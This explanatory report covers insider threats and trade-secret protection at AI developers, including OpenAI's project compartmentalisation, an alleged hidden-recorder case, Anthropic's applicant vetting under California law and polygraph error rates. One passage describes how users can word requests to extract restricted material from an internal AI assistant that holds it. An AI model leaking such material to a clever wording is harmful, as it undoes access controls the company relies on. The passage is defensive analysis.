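Trade secrets in a researcher's memory are harder to protect than those in files. Suppose a researcher has run 60 experiments on a new way of rewarding a model for correct reasoning, and 50 failed, some after weeks on thousands of chips. She takes no files when she joins a competitor, but in her first month there, a colleague proposes one of the failed experiments.

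Knowledge of a failure can be a trade secret. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law behind California's statute, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A competitor that knows the result avoids paying for the same research. The result can be protected even if the researcher takes it only in her memory.

If she recites the settings and the point at which the run collapsed, she is disclosing her old employer's results. If she explains why large training runs often become unstable and how to spot it early, she is using skill she could have built up at any leading lab. But she might say only, "I wouldn't bother with that one," which reveals no settings but saves her colleague weeks of work. If the old lab kept the result secret and nobody has published it, that remark probably discloses a secret. If her doubts come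 from general experience, the same remark is lawful, and an outsider could hardly tell the difference.

She could stay out of that decision and let her colleagues run the experiment. Her new employer could also keep her away from the closest project for a few months. Her old employer can't insist on either just because of what she remembers. It is also unlikely to find proof, because an experiment that a competitor never runs leaves no trace in its product. It can protect itself better by compartmentalising its research while she still works there, but researchers who can't see each other's failures will repeat some of them.

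### The effect on people who want to leave

OpenAI called xAI's suit an attempt to "bully and threaten" former employees and to deter others from leaving. It objected that xAI had named people accused only of changing jobs. It also pointed out that several of xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it wants to keep hiring from xAI.

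xAI's reply is that it is protecting what it spent billions of dollars to develop. It relies on trade secrets for nearly everything it makes, including weights, training data and tuning methods, and it says the files Li took could save a competitor years of work. Ignoring such a loss could also weaken its claim to have taken reasonable measures.

The reply is convincing for the suit against Li, which concerned a logged transfer and, if xAI's account is right, a written admission. It is much weaker for the suit against OpenAI, where xAI asked for time to investigate after it had sued. The law gives defendants some protection, as Lin's dismissals show. Courts can also make a company pay the other side's legal fees if it brings a trade secret claim in bad faith, but they rarely do.

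These protections come slowly and help a large company more than an engineer. The case against OpenAI lasted nearly nine months, and Li lost his job offer before any trial. An engineer who had copied nothing could lose an offer just as quickly, because a new employer has little reason to hold a job open while a court examines the evidence.

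## OpenAI: restricted projects and the hidden recorder of 2026

Reuters reported in November 2026, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that anyone with access to the company's shared code store could see the technical details of many projects they did not work on. AsiaOne republished the article. By then OpenAI, which had offered Li a job, had spent about two years restricting access to parts of its research and offices. It had also found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room, and federal agents had arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He has not been tried, and the account of his conduct below is what prosecutors allege.

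### The shared code store

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. This lets engineers reuse each other's work or fix a shared component in one place. But anyone who can read one part of a monorepo can usually read the rest, which at an AI developer can include algorithmic secrets.

Some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The company had kept code and much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

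OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights. The company has also restricted access to sensitive work since the period its critics described.

Both accounts can be true, because the five people were partly describing earlier years and "much" of the most sensitive work is not all of it. Keeping the weights elsewhere also does not protect any methods in the shared code.

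The store was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be thieves. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so a company can no longer count on intruders failing to find what they want.

### Tents, turnstiles and offline computers

OpenAI's staff call their version of compartmentalisation "tenting". Only named people whom the company has admitted to a project may see its files or talk about it. In 2024 the company applied this rule to o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, McKay's summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, says that employees could discuss o1 in shared office areas only if the company had cleared them for the project.

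The early version was crude, and one person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing." If someone working on data for a tented model needed a single result from inside the tent, the company had to either admit them to the whole project, which made the tent less secure, or leave them to guess. RAND's imaginary Dr. Chen avoided this problem because the other team could send her a summary. OpenAI has since refined its rules, McKay reports, though the principle remains. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project.

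OpenAI uses fingerprint scanners to control the doors to some areas. It keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Other systems are deny-by-default, which means they cannot reach an outside network unless someone has approved the connection. A blocklist would be more permissive, since a thief would only have to find a destination that nobody had listed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the controls are meant to protect model weights. They suit that purpose well, but they cannot stop a researcher from remembering a method.

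By November 2026 the offices also had turnstiles, "tented spaces", and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, with different access rules. Constantin (2026) gives these details in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing a second Financial Times report that also said OpenAI had hired from the CIA.

OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to its security team who said that DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI accused the Chinese company of distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek has not commented. Fingerprint doors and tents would not prevent distillation, because a rival can collect outputs as an ordinary customer, without an insider.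 OpenAI did add separate measures against it.

Tenting also left the company's general infrastructure in need of work. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. That figure comes from one of Reuters' sources.

Meta restricts access more simply, by building. Its Superintelligence Lab, which develops its most advanced AI, occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that is closed to other staff. Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A guard can enforce this rule without knowing which projects a person works on, and it applies regardless of rank or nationality. It also prevents casual conversations between the lab and the rest of the company, including useful ones. Meta would still need finer limits within the building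 to protect one project from the staff of another.

### The case against Alfozan

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and legal US resident since 2020, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. That same month, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had strengthened its staff vetting. Neither fact shows what checks OpenAI ran on him or whether they missed anything.

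The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the main events. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found the recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the company determined that it had been installed two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings.

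Prosecutors allege that he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the complaint, adds that he left a bag unattended in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder like the first. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

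He faces one count under the Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. The count covers using a device to intercept spoken communications or "endeavoring" to do so, which can include an attempt that captured nothing. This mattered early on because OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Prosecutors have not had to prove that the room's conversations were trade secrets. If they added a charge of trade secret theft, the defence could cite the openness of OpenAI's code and offices, as Ding's defence cited Google's wide internal access at his trial.

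Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially refused bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that, in his ruling of 19 October, he found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Prosecutors had pointed to the Saudi consulate's offer to help fund Alfozan's release, and to frequent messages in 2025 and 2026 between him and a member of the Saudi royal family. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays the allegation that the royal was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. Alfozan's lawyers disputed that he would flee.

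The messages show a possible motive, but an engineer discussing a job back home would send similar ones. Ding's contacts with the Chinese state came after his copying. Alfozan's alleged Saudi contacts overlap with the alleged recording, which makes a connection easier to suspect but does not prove that he was recording for anyone.

Tse changed course on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported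 that the judge set bond at $1 million, with Alfozan to pay half and three old friends to guarantee the rest. He was also to wear an ankle monitor.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, with a hearing due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Investigators now reported dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them involving foreign government representatives, along with transcripts that he had sorted by date and subject. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) said many of the discussions "may contain trade secrets", but the charge was still interception. His lawyer said he was complying with every condition of his release.

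### What the room's defences did

Gioino reports that only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room. That rule did not stop anyone from walking in when the room was empty, so whoever planted the recorder did not need a reservation. A door that opened only for authorised people would have been a stronger barrier, and investigators could have compared its entry log with the camera footage. However, a colleague can still hold a door open or, as Ding did, lend a badge.

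OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was hidden there. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, and for more than four hours on the 28th, the day of the alleged installation. This footage became useful once someone had found the recorder, but a guard watching it live would have seen an employee in his own workplace and had little reason to stop him. The footage also doesn't establish that he hid the recorder, only that he was near the room.

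By 5 October the company had put a camera inside the room, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. His entry that day is weak evidence of how well OpenAI normally guarded the room, since the company was already working with the FBI and watching for someone to come back. A permanent camera inside could record the whiteboards and faces that the company wants to protect. Filming the door from outside, without sound, would show who went in, which is the main question.

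The Justice Department says only that OpenAI "personnel discovered" the recorder, so a routine sweep may have found it, or someone may have noticed it by chance. If OpenAI's estimate of the installation date is right, personnel found the recorder within two days. But some of the recordings that prosecutors now describe may have been made before that date, in which case an earlier device or visit went unnoticed.

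Routine searches of rooms for hidden devices have an advantage over most controls in this field because they inspect rooms rather than people. Staff do not have to report their friendships or let anyone read their messages. A company can search its most sensitive rooms at irregular times and again before an important meeting, regardless of who works nearby.

Tenting makes such inspections more important. When a company tells staff to stop discussing projects in shared areas, they move those conversations into closed rooms, so a recorder in one of those rooms captures more than it would have before. Offline computers and deny-by-default networks don't prevent someone from recording a conversation.

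### An assistant that can read everything

Prosecutors allege that about six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan began asking an AI tool that OpenAI provides for its staff about building addresses, calendars, which meeting rooms could hold six or more people, and where executives usually met external partners. According to a court filing that Reuters described, he also used the tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

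In assistants of this kind, a search program usually looks through an index of the company's documents, chats and calendars for passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. To build the index, the company gives the search program an account that can read nearly everything. If the program also uses that account's permissions to answer questions, every employee can in effect read nearly everything too.

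This undoes compartmentalisation without anyone opening a restricted file. Dr. Chen is allowed to see only a summary of the other team's training recipe. If the assistant doesn't enforce that limit, she could ask for the recipe's settings and get a list of them. The original document's log would show that the search program opened it, and her name would appear only in the assistant's own log.

To prevent this, the search program must check the user's permissions before it passes any text to the language model. One way is to store each document's access list with its passages in the index. The lists must stay current, because if a researcher leaves a project on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she keeps her access through the assistant for four days. Giving the model everything and instructing it to withhold restricted material is much less secure, since a user may find a wording that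 gets the material out. Even a refusal can reveal something if it names a secret project.

Permission checks also don't protect a document whose permissions are wrong. An old planning document mistakenly left open to the whole company may do no harm for years because nobody knows it exists, but an assistant will find it in seconds. The monorepo had the same weakness, because its size had partly protected material that access rules should have protected.

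Alfozan allegedly asked where a building was and how many people a room held. Most employees need such information, and no sensible permission rule would hide it from an engineer, but combined answers can show where and when leaders are likely to talk. He also allegedly asked about Saudi visits. If the tool answered those questions, either OpenAI had given engineers too much access to the source documents, or the tool used documents that Alfozan was not permitted to open. The reported evidence does not establish which happened.

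OpenAI logged the questions, and investigators later used the log. Gioino asked the company whether the prompts had alerted it before it found the recorder, but it had not replied when she published. An automatic alert would have been hard to design. People often ask about rooms, so a rule that flags such questions would produce too many innocent ones to review, and a rule triggered by the words "Saudi Arabia" would tend to pick out Saudi staff. A narrower rule could flag repeated questions about executives' calendars from anyone who does not work with those executives.

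Reading everyone's prompts would intrude much further than that, because employees may ask an assistant about sick leave or how to word a complaint about a manager. Once OpenAI had found the recorder, it could search the log only for questions about that room.

### What secrecy costs research

City AM reports that tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The person who complained of having "everything or nothing" makes the same point as an insider. Neither gives a figure for the delay, and OpenAI has not published one. The effect probably varies a great deal between projects. A team with a clear task and its own data may hardly notice the restrictions, while the engineers who maintain shared training software have to work with every project and will face the restrictions on all of them.

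The gain is as hard to measure, but part of it is simple arithmetic. If 2,000 people can read a training method and it turns up at a competitor, investigators have 2,000 possible sources, nearly all of them innocent. Keeping the method in a tent of 40 would leave 1,960 fewer people to suspect, and a dishonest employee chosen at random would have only a 2% chance of being able to read it. The real odds are worse, because a spy would try to join the tent. Although tenting slows staff down, it can also spare most of them from scrutiny.

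Former and current staff disagree with management about whether OpenAI has given up enough speed for security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders and hostile states, and that its recent actions show the security programme "doing its job". *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who sided with the critics after the arrest, saying that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

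DePue's explanation fits the years of warnings that Reuters describes, and a company that moves a quarter of its production engineers to security has presumably concluded that it had fallen behind. Those engineers are not building products in the meantime. But some "tighter controls" disrupt work much more than others. Splitting up a monorepo or tenting a research programme takes time from hundreds of people, while locking an executive conference room and checking behind its television takes no time from researchers.

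## Anthropic and false applicants: background checks and California law

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude AI models, told investors in 2026 that people had been "seeking employment" there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. Constantin quotes the warning from the company's filing for its November share offering. A hiring check is meant to keep the wrong person from being hired, whereas OpenAI's tents and locked rooms limit what employees can reach. In California, an applicant has a right to read much of what the check finds. Some security specialists want Congress to remove that right for jobs in technology companies.

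### Remote workers with borrowed names

Anthropic does not name a country in its warning, but the best-documented false applicants are North Koreans who take remote technology jobs to earn money for their government. The worker applies using a real American's identity. The employer mails a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in the United States. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a "laptop farm".

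In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. The month before, agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million, but the case has not yet gone to trial. An earlier round of searches covered 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, according to the Justice Department.

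A larger case has ended in prison sentences. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million.

That comes to about $50,000 for each company, which looks like wages rather than payment for trade secrets. The victims prosecutors described in October included healthcare, cybersecurity, retail and manufacturing organisations. These figures show that false applicants regularly pass ordinary hiring checks, though not that spies have entered AI developers this way. But an impostor hired to earn wages still has a working account, and answers to a government that might also want an AI developer's trade secrets.

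### Former spies on the payroll

Anthropic says it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Constantin reports that it has also recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles. Anthropic warns in its filing that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16. These figures come from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, adds that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

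Counterintelligence includes tracking outside attackers as well as watching staff, so the counts don't show how many people vet applicants. They are still legally relevant because California's strictest rules apply to reports that an employer buys from an outside firm, and a company with its own investigators can do more of the work itself.

### Two laws on bought-in reports

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers firms that compile information about people for employers as well as for lenders. Before ordering a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. If the employer plans to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute an error with the reporting firm, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

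California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) goes further. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written authorisation and let the applicant request a copy of the report. An applicant who requests one receives it whether or not the company hires them.

ICRAA applies to information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, however the firm obtained it, whereas the extra federal rules on "investigative" reports apply only when the firm has interviewed people who know the applicant. Anyone who breaks ICRAA can owe the applicant $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An employer that looks up court records itself must normally share those with the applicant too.

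### Identity, jobs and degrees

Vetting starts with proof of identity. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers US applicants and staff, lists passports, visas and driving licences among the documents the company may collect to verify who someone is. Checking these documents can expose an invented person or a crude forgery, but it is much less effective when an applicant uses someone else's identity, because the name, birth date and Social Security number belong to a real American with a clean record. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received a five-year prison sentence for his part in a scheme that sold stolen identities to North Korean workers. The workers used those identities to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

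An employer therefore has to establish that the applicant is the person on the document. It can compare the applicant's face with the photograph at an office interview and again on the first day, when the new hire collects a laptop. These checks are a small burden on honest applicants and defeat a laptop farm unless somebody else turns up in the worker's place. In a statement published by the Justice Department, FBI official Roman Rozhavsky asked companies to improve their vetting of remote workers in particular.

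Federal law requires every US employer to inspect proof of a new hire's identity and permission to work, normally within three business days of the start date. The employee chooses which accepted documents to show. Employers can break discrimination law by demanding particular documents from non-citizens, a problem General Motors has faced.

In the next check, Anthropic may contact referees to confirm an applicant's previous jobs and qualifications. A university can confirm that it awarded a degree, and a former manager can confirm that someone held a post, but each confirms the record of a named person, who may not be the applicant. An applicant using a real engineer's name may therefore pass this check, as may a trained infiltrator who earned every qualification they claim.

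AI has also made documents and interviews less informative. OpenAI found that people running a deceptive job-application scheme used its models to write tailored résumés in bulk and to answer interview questions in real time. Anthropic (2025) reported that fraudsters use AI to create false identities. Interviewers can still learn a good deal by asking candidates to explain a project in depth in person, though this mainly tests skill.

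California employers can't ask applicants about their past pay, so an applicant who offers payslips as proof of a job can black out the figures.

### Criminal records and sanctions lists

Anthropic carries out basic criminal record checks where they are relevant to the role and the law permits them. These checks reveal past convictions, which may matter a great deal for some posts, but they won't identify a first-time thief. A foreign intelligence service is also unlikely to choose an agent who would fail an ordinary check.

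California's Fair Chance Act forbids employers with five or more staff to ask about convictions before making a conditional offer. An employer that then wants to withdraw the offer over a conviction must weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. It must send the applicant a notice and a copy of any report, then wait at least five business days for a reply. Anthropic's policy allows it to collect screening results before it makes a "formal offer". In California, those results may lawfully include convictions only if the company has already made a conditional offer. ICRAA generally bars background-check firms from reporting convictions more than seven years old.

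Debt is another possible warning sign, since someone short of money may be easier to bribe. California usually bars employers from using credit reports in hiring but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. An AI developer could therefore use credit reports when hiring for many research jobs. Anthropic's published list of pre-employment checks doesn't include a credit report.

The list does include searches for people under sanctions, with whom American companies may not do business, and for "politically exposed persons", who hold prominent public positions and may pose a higher risk of bribery. A sanctions search finds only people a government has already named, and only if they apply under that name or a known alias. It would have missed everyone in the laptop farm cases who used an unlisted American's identity.

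Name searches also flag innocent people. In 2011 a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report carried an alert that he might be on the US Treasury's sanctions list. TransUnion, the credit agency that supplied the alert, had compared only first and last names. When *TransUnion v. Ramirez* reached the Supreme Court in 2021, it covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the careless matching because TransUnion had sent their alerts to businesses. The case concerned credit, but an employer that relies on a name match alone can make the same mistake.

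### Outside interests and foreign ties

To look for conflicts of interest, a company can ask applicants about other jobs, directorships, investments and research funding, then compare their answers with company registers and published papers. This finds public roles that an applicant failed to mention, but not conflicts that start later, as Ding's did. A California employer can forbid its staff to work for a competitor while they are employed, though not afterwards, so it has a strong legal basis for asking about current outside work. Anthropic's list of checks does not cover outside interests, though an employer may ask about them separately.

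A review of foreign ties looks for ways a government could influence the applicant, such as an undisclosed salary, a scholarship that carries obligations, or relatives whom officials could threaten. Published papers and company records can reveal the salary or scholarship, but public records can't show whether a government has threatened someone's parents. Most immigrants have family abroad, so a foreign tie is weak evidence about a person's loyalty.

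Anthropic collects nationality and country of birth to check whether someone is allowed to work and to meet its obligations to governments. Its published checks don't include a review of foreign ties, and it is unclear whether its internal risk staff conduct one. Reports on OpenAI's vetting also don't show which of these checks it uses.

An investigator may look for such ties in an applicant's public social media posts, although a report on those posts by an outside firm falls under the two reporting laws. California's Labor Code forbids employers to ask applicants for the password to a personal social media account, to ask for its contents, or to make them open it in front of an interviewer. The law defines social media broadly enough to include email and text messages. Its exception for investigating employee misconduct doesn't extend to screening every applicant. Federal law also bars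 most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

### The argument over showing the report

Lyons (2026) argues in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that ICRAA makes it harder to catch spies. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps US companies counter economic espionage. He pointed out that a company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. He wants Congress to let companies check their employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test that the US government normally applies to businesses. He argued that ICRAA in effect prevents such checks because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

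An applicant's background report might connect her with a laboratory run by the Chinese military. If she does work for it, her superiors could learn from the report which connection exposed her and hide it better next time. This is a real drawback, since they would learn less from a refusal without reasons.

But the firm may have taken the laboratory from a paper by another researcher with the same name. She could clear that up in a day with a letter from her university, but not if she never sees the report. She would learn only that Anthropic or OpenAI had turned her down, and the next developer that buys from the same firm may do the same. Ramirez, by contrast, found out about his alert because the car dealer told him.

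Lyons's own evidence strengthens the case for letting her reply. He testified that researchers in foreign talent programmes frequently do not know that the sponsoring organisation works under contract for the Chinese government. An honest recruit could therefore have the kind of connection an assessment looks for, with an innocent explanation that only the recruit can give. Lyons also urged Congress to target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, and a secret finding against someone who was deceived would go against that advice.

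ICRAA leaves more room for secrecy than his testimony suggests. It requires employers to get consent and provide a copy of the report, but it doesn't forbid an assessment. A reporting firm doesn't have to name people it interviewed solely for the report. An employer investigating someone it already suspects of wrongdoing doesn't have to give notice or a copy. The Act also doesn't require employers to hand over every note their own investigators write. California's general privacy law gives applicants some right to see and correct that kind of information, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges such rights where the law grants them.

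When the US government refuses someone access to classified information, a 1995 executive order entitles that person to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply and appeal. The order makes a narrow exception for cases in which those steps would damage national security. The agencies that follow it face the same foreign intelligence services that worry Lyons. It is hard to see why a private employer protecting trade secrets should have to explain less. Congress could let a reporting firm conceal how it found a connection but require it to state what the connection was. This would protect most methods and let the applicant correct mistakes.

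### Overriding California

Lyons asked Congress to override ICRAA for technology companies. Just Security proposes overriding only the relevant state procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI roles, so everyone else would keep those protections. The narrower version is better because an accountant at a software company has no more access to model weights than an accountant anywhere else.

Neither version would achieve what Lyons wants, because a rejected spy would still receive a copy under the FCRA. Hired applicants would lose the right to a copy from their employer and have to request their file from the reporting firm. Rejected applicants would lose ICRAA's fuller description of the inquiry and its $10,000 minimum in damages, which give employers a reason to follow the rules.

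The FCRA has a national security exception to the rule that employers must give applicants copies of their reports. Only federal agencies can use it, and only in investigations about access to classified information. Congress would have to extend it to cover private companies hiring for unclassified work. That would let employers reject applicants on evidence the applicants never see, which is a much bigger change than reducing state paperwork.

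### Letting the government hold the evidence

Alternatively, a federal agency could do the sensitive part of the check. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. Such partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and protecting data centres. The memorandum does not specify whom the agencies would check, what records they would search or how a person could reply. Just Security suggests that the government could keep counterintelligence information to itself and send the developer only a recommendation about access.

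Federal agencies can search intelligence that companies are not allowed to see. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith argued more broadly that strategically important technology has moved from government laboratories into private companies and that security agencies should follow it there. ICRAA would probably not apply to a recommendation that a federal agency provides for free, because the Act governs firms that compile reports for a fee.

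However, a bare recommendation gives the applicant nothing to correct. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and amend federal records about themselves, but it generally covers only US citizens and permanent residents, and it exempts classified material. A researcher on a work visa would usually have no rights under it, although a check on foreign ties would be more likely to flag that researcher than a US-born citizen.

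The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his job in 1953 after the government withdrew his security clearance based on statements from people he could not question. The court ruled in his favour because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised that procedure. The four words on vetting in Memorandum 11 hardly authorise such a procedure either. Unlike Greene's employer, which could not ignore the loss of his clearance, a developer would be free to ignore a recommendation, but few companies would hire someone against an intelligence agency's advice.

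The 120 days ran out in early October 2026. No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership or published rules for one. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives describe the help as often one-sided. The administration has meanwhile disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft, according to a New York Times report relayed in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Agencies are therefore less likely to have investigators to spare for AI developers.

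In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, the legal scholar Eichensehr (2026) urges Congress to find out which other key companies are at risk of espionage without knowing it, and to push both companies and the executive branch to improve their defences. Senator Jim Banks told Fox that a provision of the annual defence bill would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, and he singled out Chinese nationals who work in US AI labs. The provision would send information from employers to the government, whereas help with vetting would send it from the government to employers. Without safeguards, employees might never learn that their company had reported them.

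### What a rejected applicant can contest

An applicant who loses a job over a false statement in a purchased background report can make the reporting firm correct it, but the job may no longer be open by then. The FCRA sets no fixed waiting period between giving the applicant a copy of the report and the final rejection, and a 30-day investigation is long by the standards of AI recruitment. When the issue is a conviction, California's Fair Chance Act gives applicants five more business days to reply if they are gathering evidence that the record is wrong. After a final rejection, they can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

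An applicant can also challenge the procedure. ICRAA lets applicants sue a developer that ordered an investigative report without notice or consent, even if the report was entirely accurate. This gives employers a reason to get their notice and consent forms right. ICRAA is much less help to a person whom the company's own investigators researched from published papers, since that person may not know about the research.

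Accurate information is the hardest for an applicant to challenge. Suppose a report correctly states that an applicant once held a Chinese government scholarship, and the developer rejects her as too great a risk. She can explain the scholarship, but neither reporting law lets her appeal the decision. She would need to show that the developer's real reason was her national origin, ancestry or another characteristic that discrimination law protects. The report would be useful evidence because it shows what the company knew when it rejected her. If the company had received a recommendation from a federal agency instead, the government would keep that evidence, and Memorandum 11 expressly creates no right that she could enforce to get it.

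## Polygraphs at US weapons laboratories: how many innocent people a test flags

Background checks are of little use for identifying employees who become disloyal after they are hired. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to find such people with polygraphs (lie detectors). A polygraph charts breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions, and an examiner infers deception from unusually strong reactions. The department dropped most of the programme after scientists calculated how many loyal employees it would flag for each spy. The same calculation applies to software that monitors access to an AI developer's files.

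### Testing the scientists

In 1998 US intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information.

The Department of Energy began polygraph screening in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department proposed covering 3,000 people that August, and Congress raised the number to 13,000 in the autumn. A further law in 2000 took the potential total above 20,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said that testing 800 would be enough.

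Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. CBS News' *Turmoil At A Nuclear Lab* reported that scientists at Sandia, another of the laboratories, complained that examiners also asked about medication, despite promises not to. Some threatened to refuse the test. Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000) quoted Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia, as saying the screening made staff feel like "widgets rather than highly trained scientists and engineers".

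Their main objection was that most of the people a polygraph flagged would be innocent. In *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), Sandia's Senior Scientists and Engineers, a group that advises the laboratory's management, imagined testing 5,000 employees, 50 of them subversives. A test that was right 90% of the time would flag 45 subversives and 495 innocent people, so 91.7% of those flagged would be innocent. The department expected to flag only about 2% of staff, but the group pointed out that adjusting a test to flag fewer people also makes it miss more of the guilty. Polygraphs had already failed to expose Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

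### Ten spies among 10,000

Congress told the department to take account of a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. That review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), measured accuracy from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that such tests can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when people have no training in beating them.

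Screening is harder than investigating a specific incident because the questions are more ambiguous. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an honest scientist who is asked about revealing classified information may not know whether a careless remark at a conference counts. The committee judged that polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening.

The committee then considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It generously assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. An examiner must also choose a threshold, which is how strong a reaction counts as failing. The committee calculated results for a strict threshold that catches most spies and a lenient one that lets most innocent people pass.

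| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
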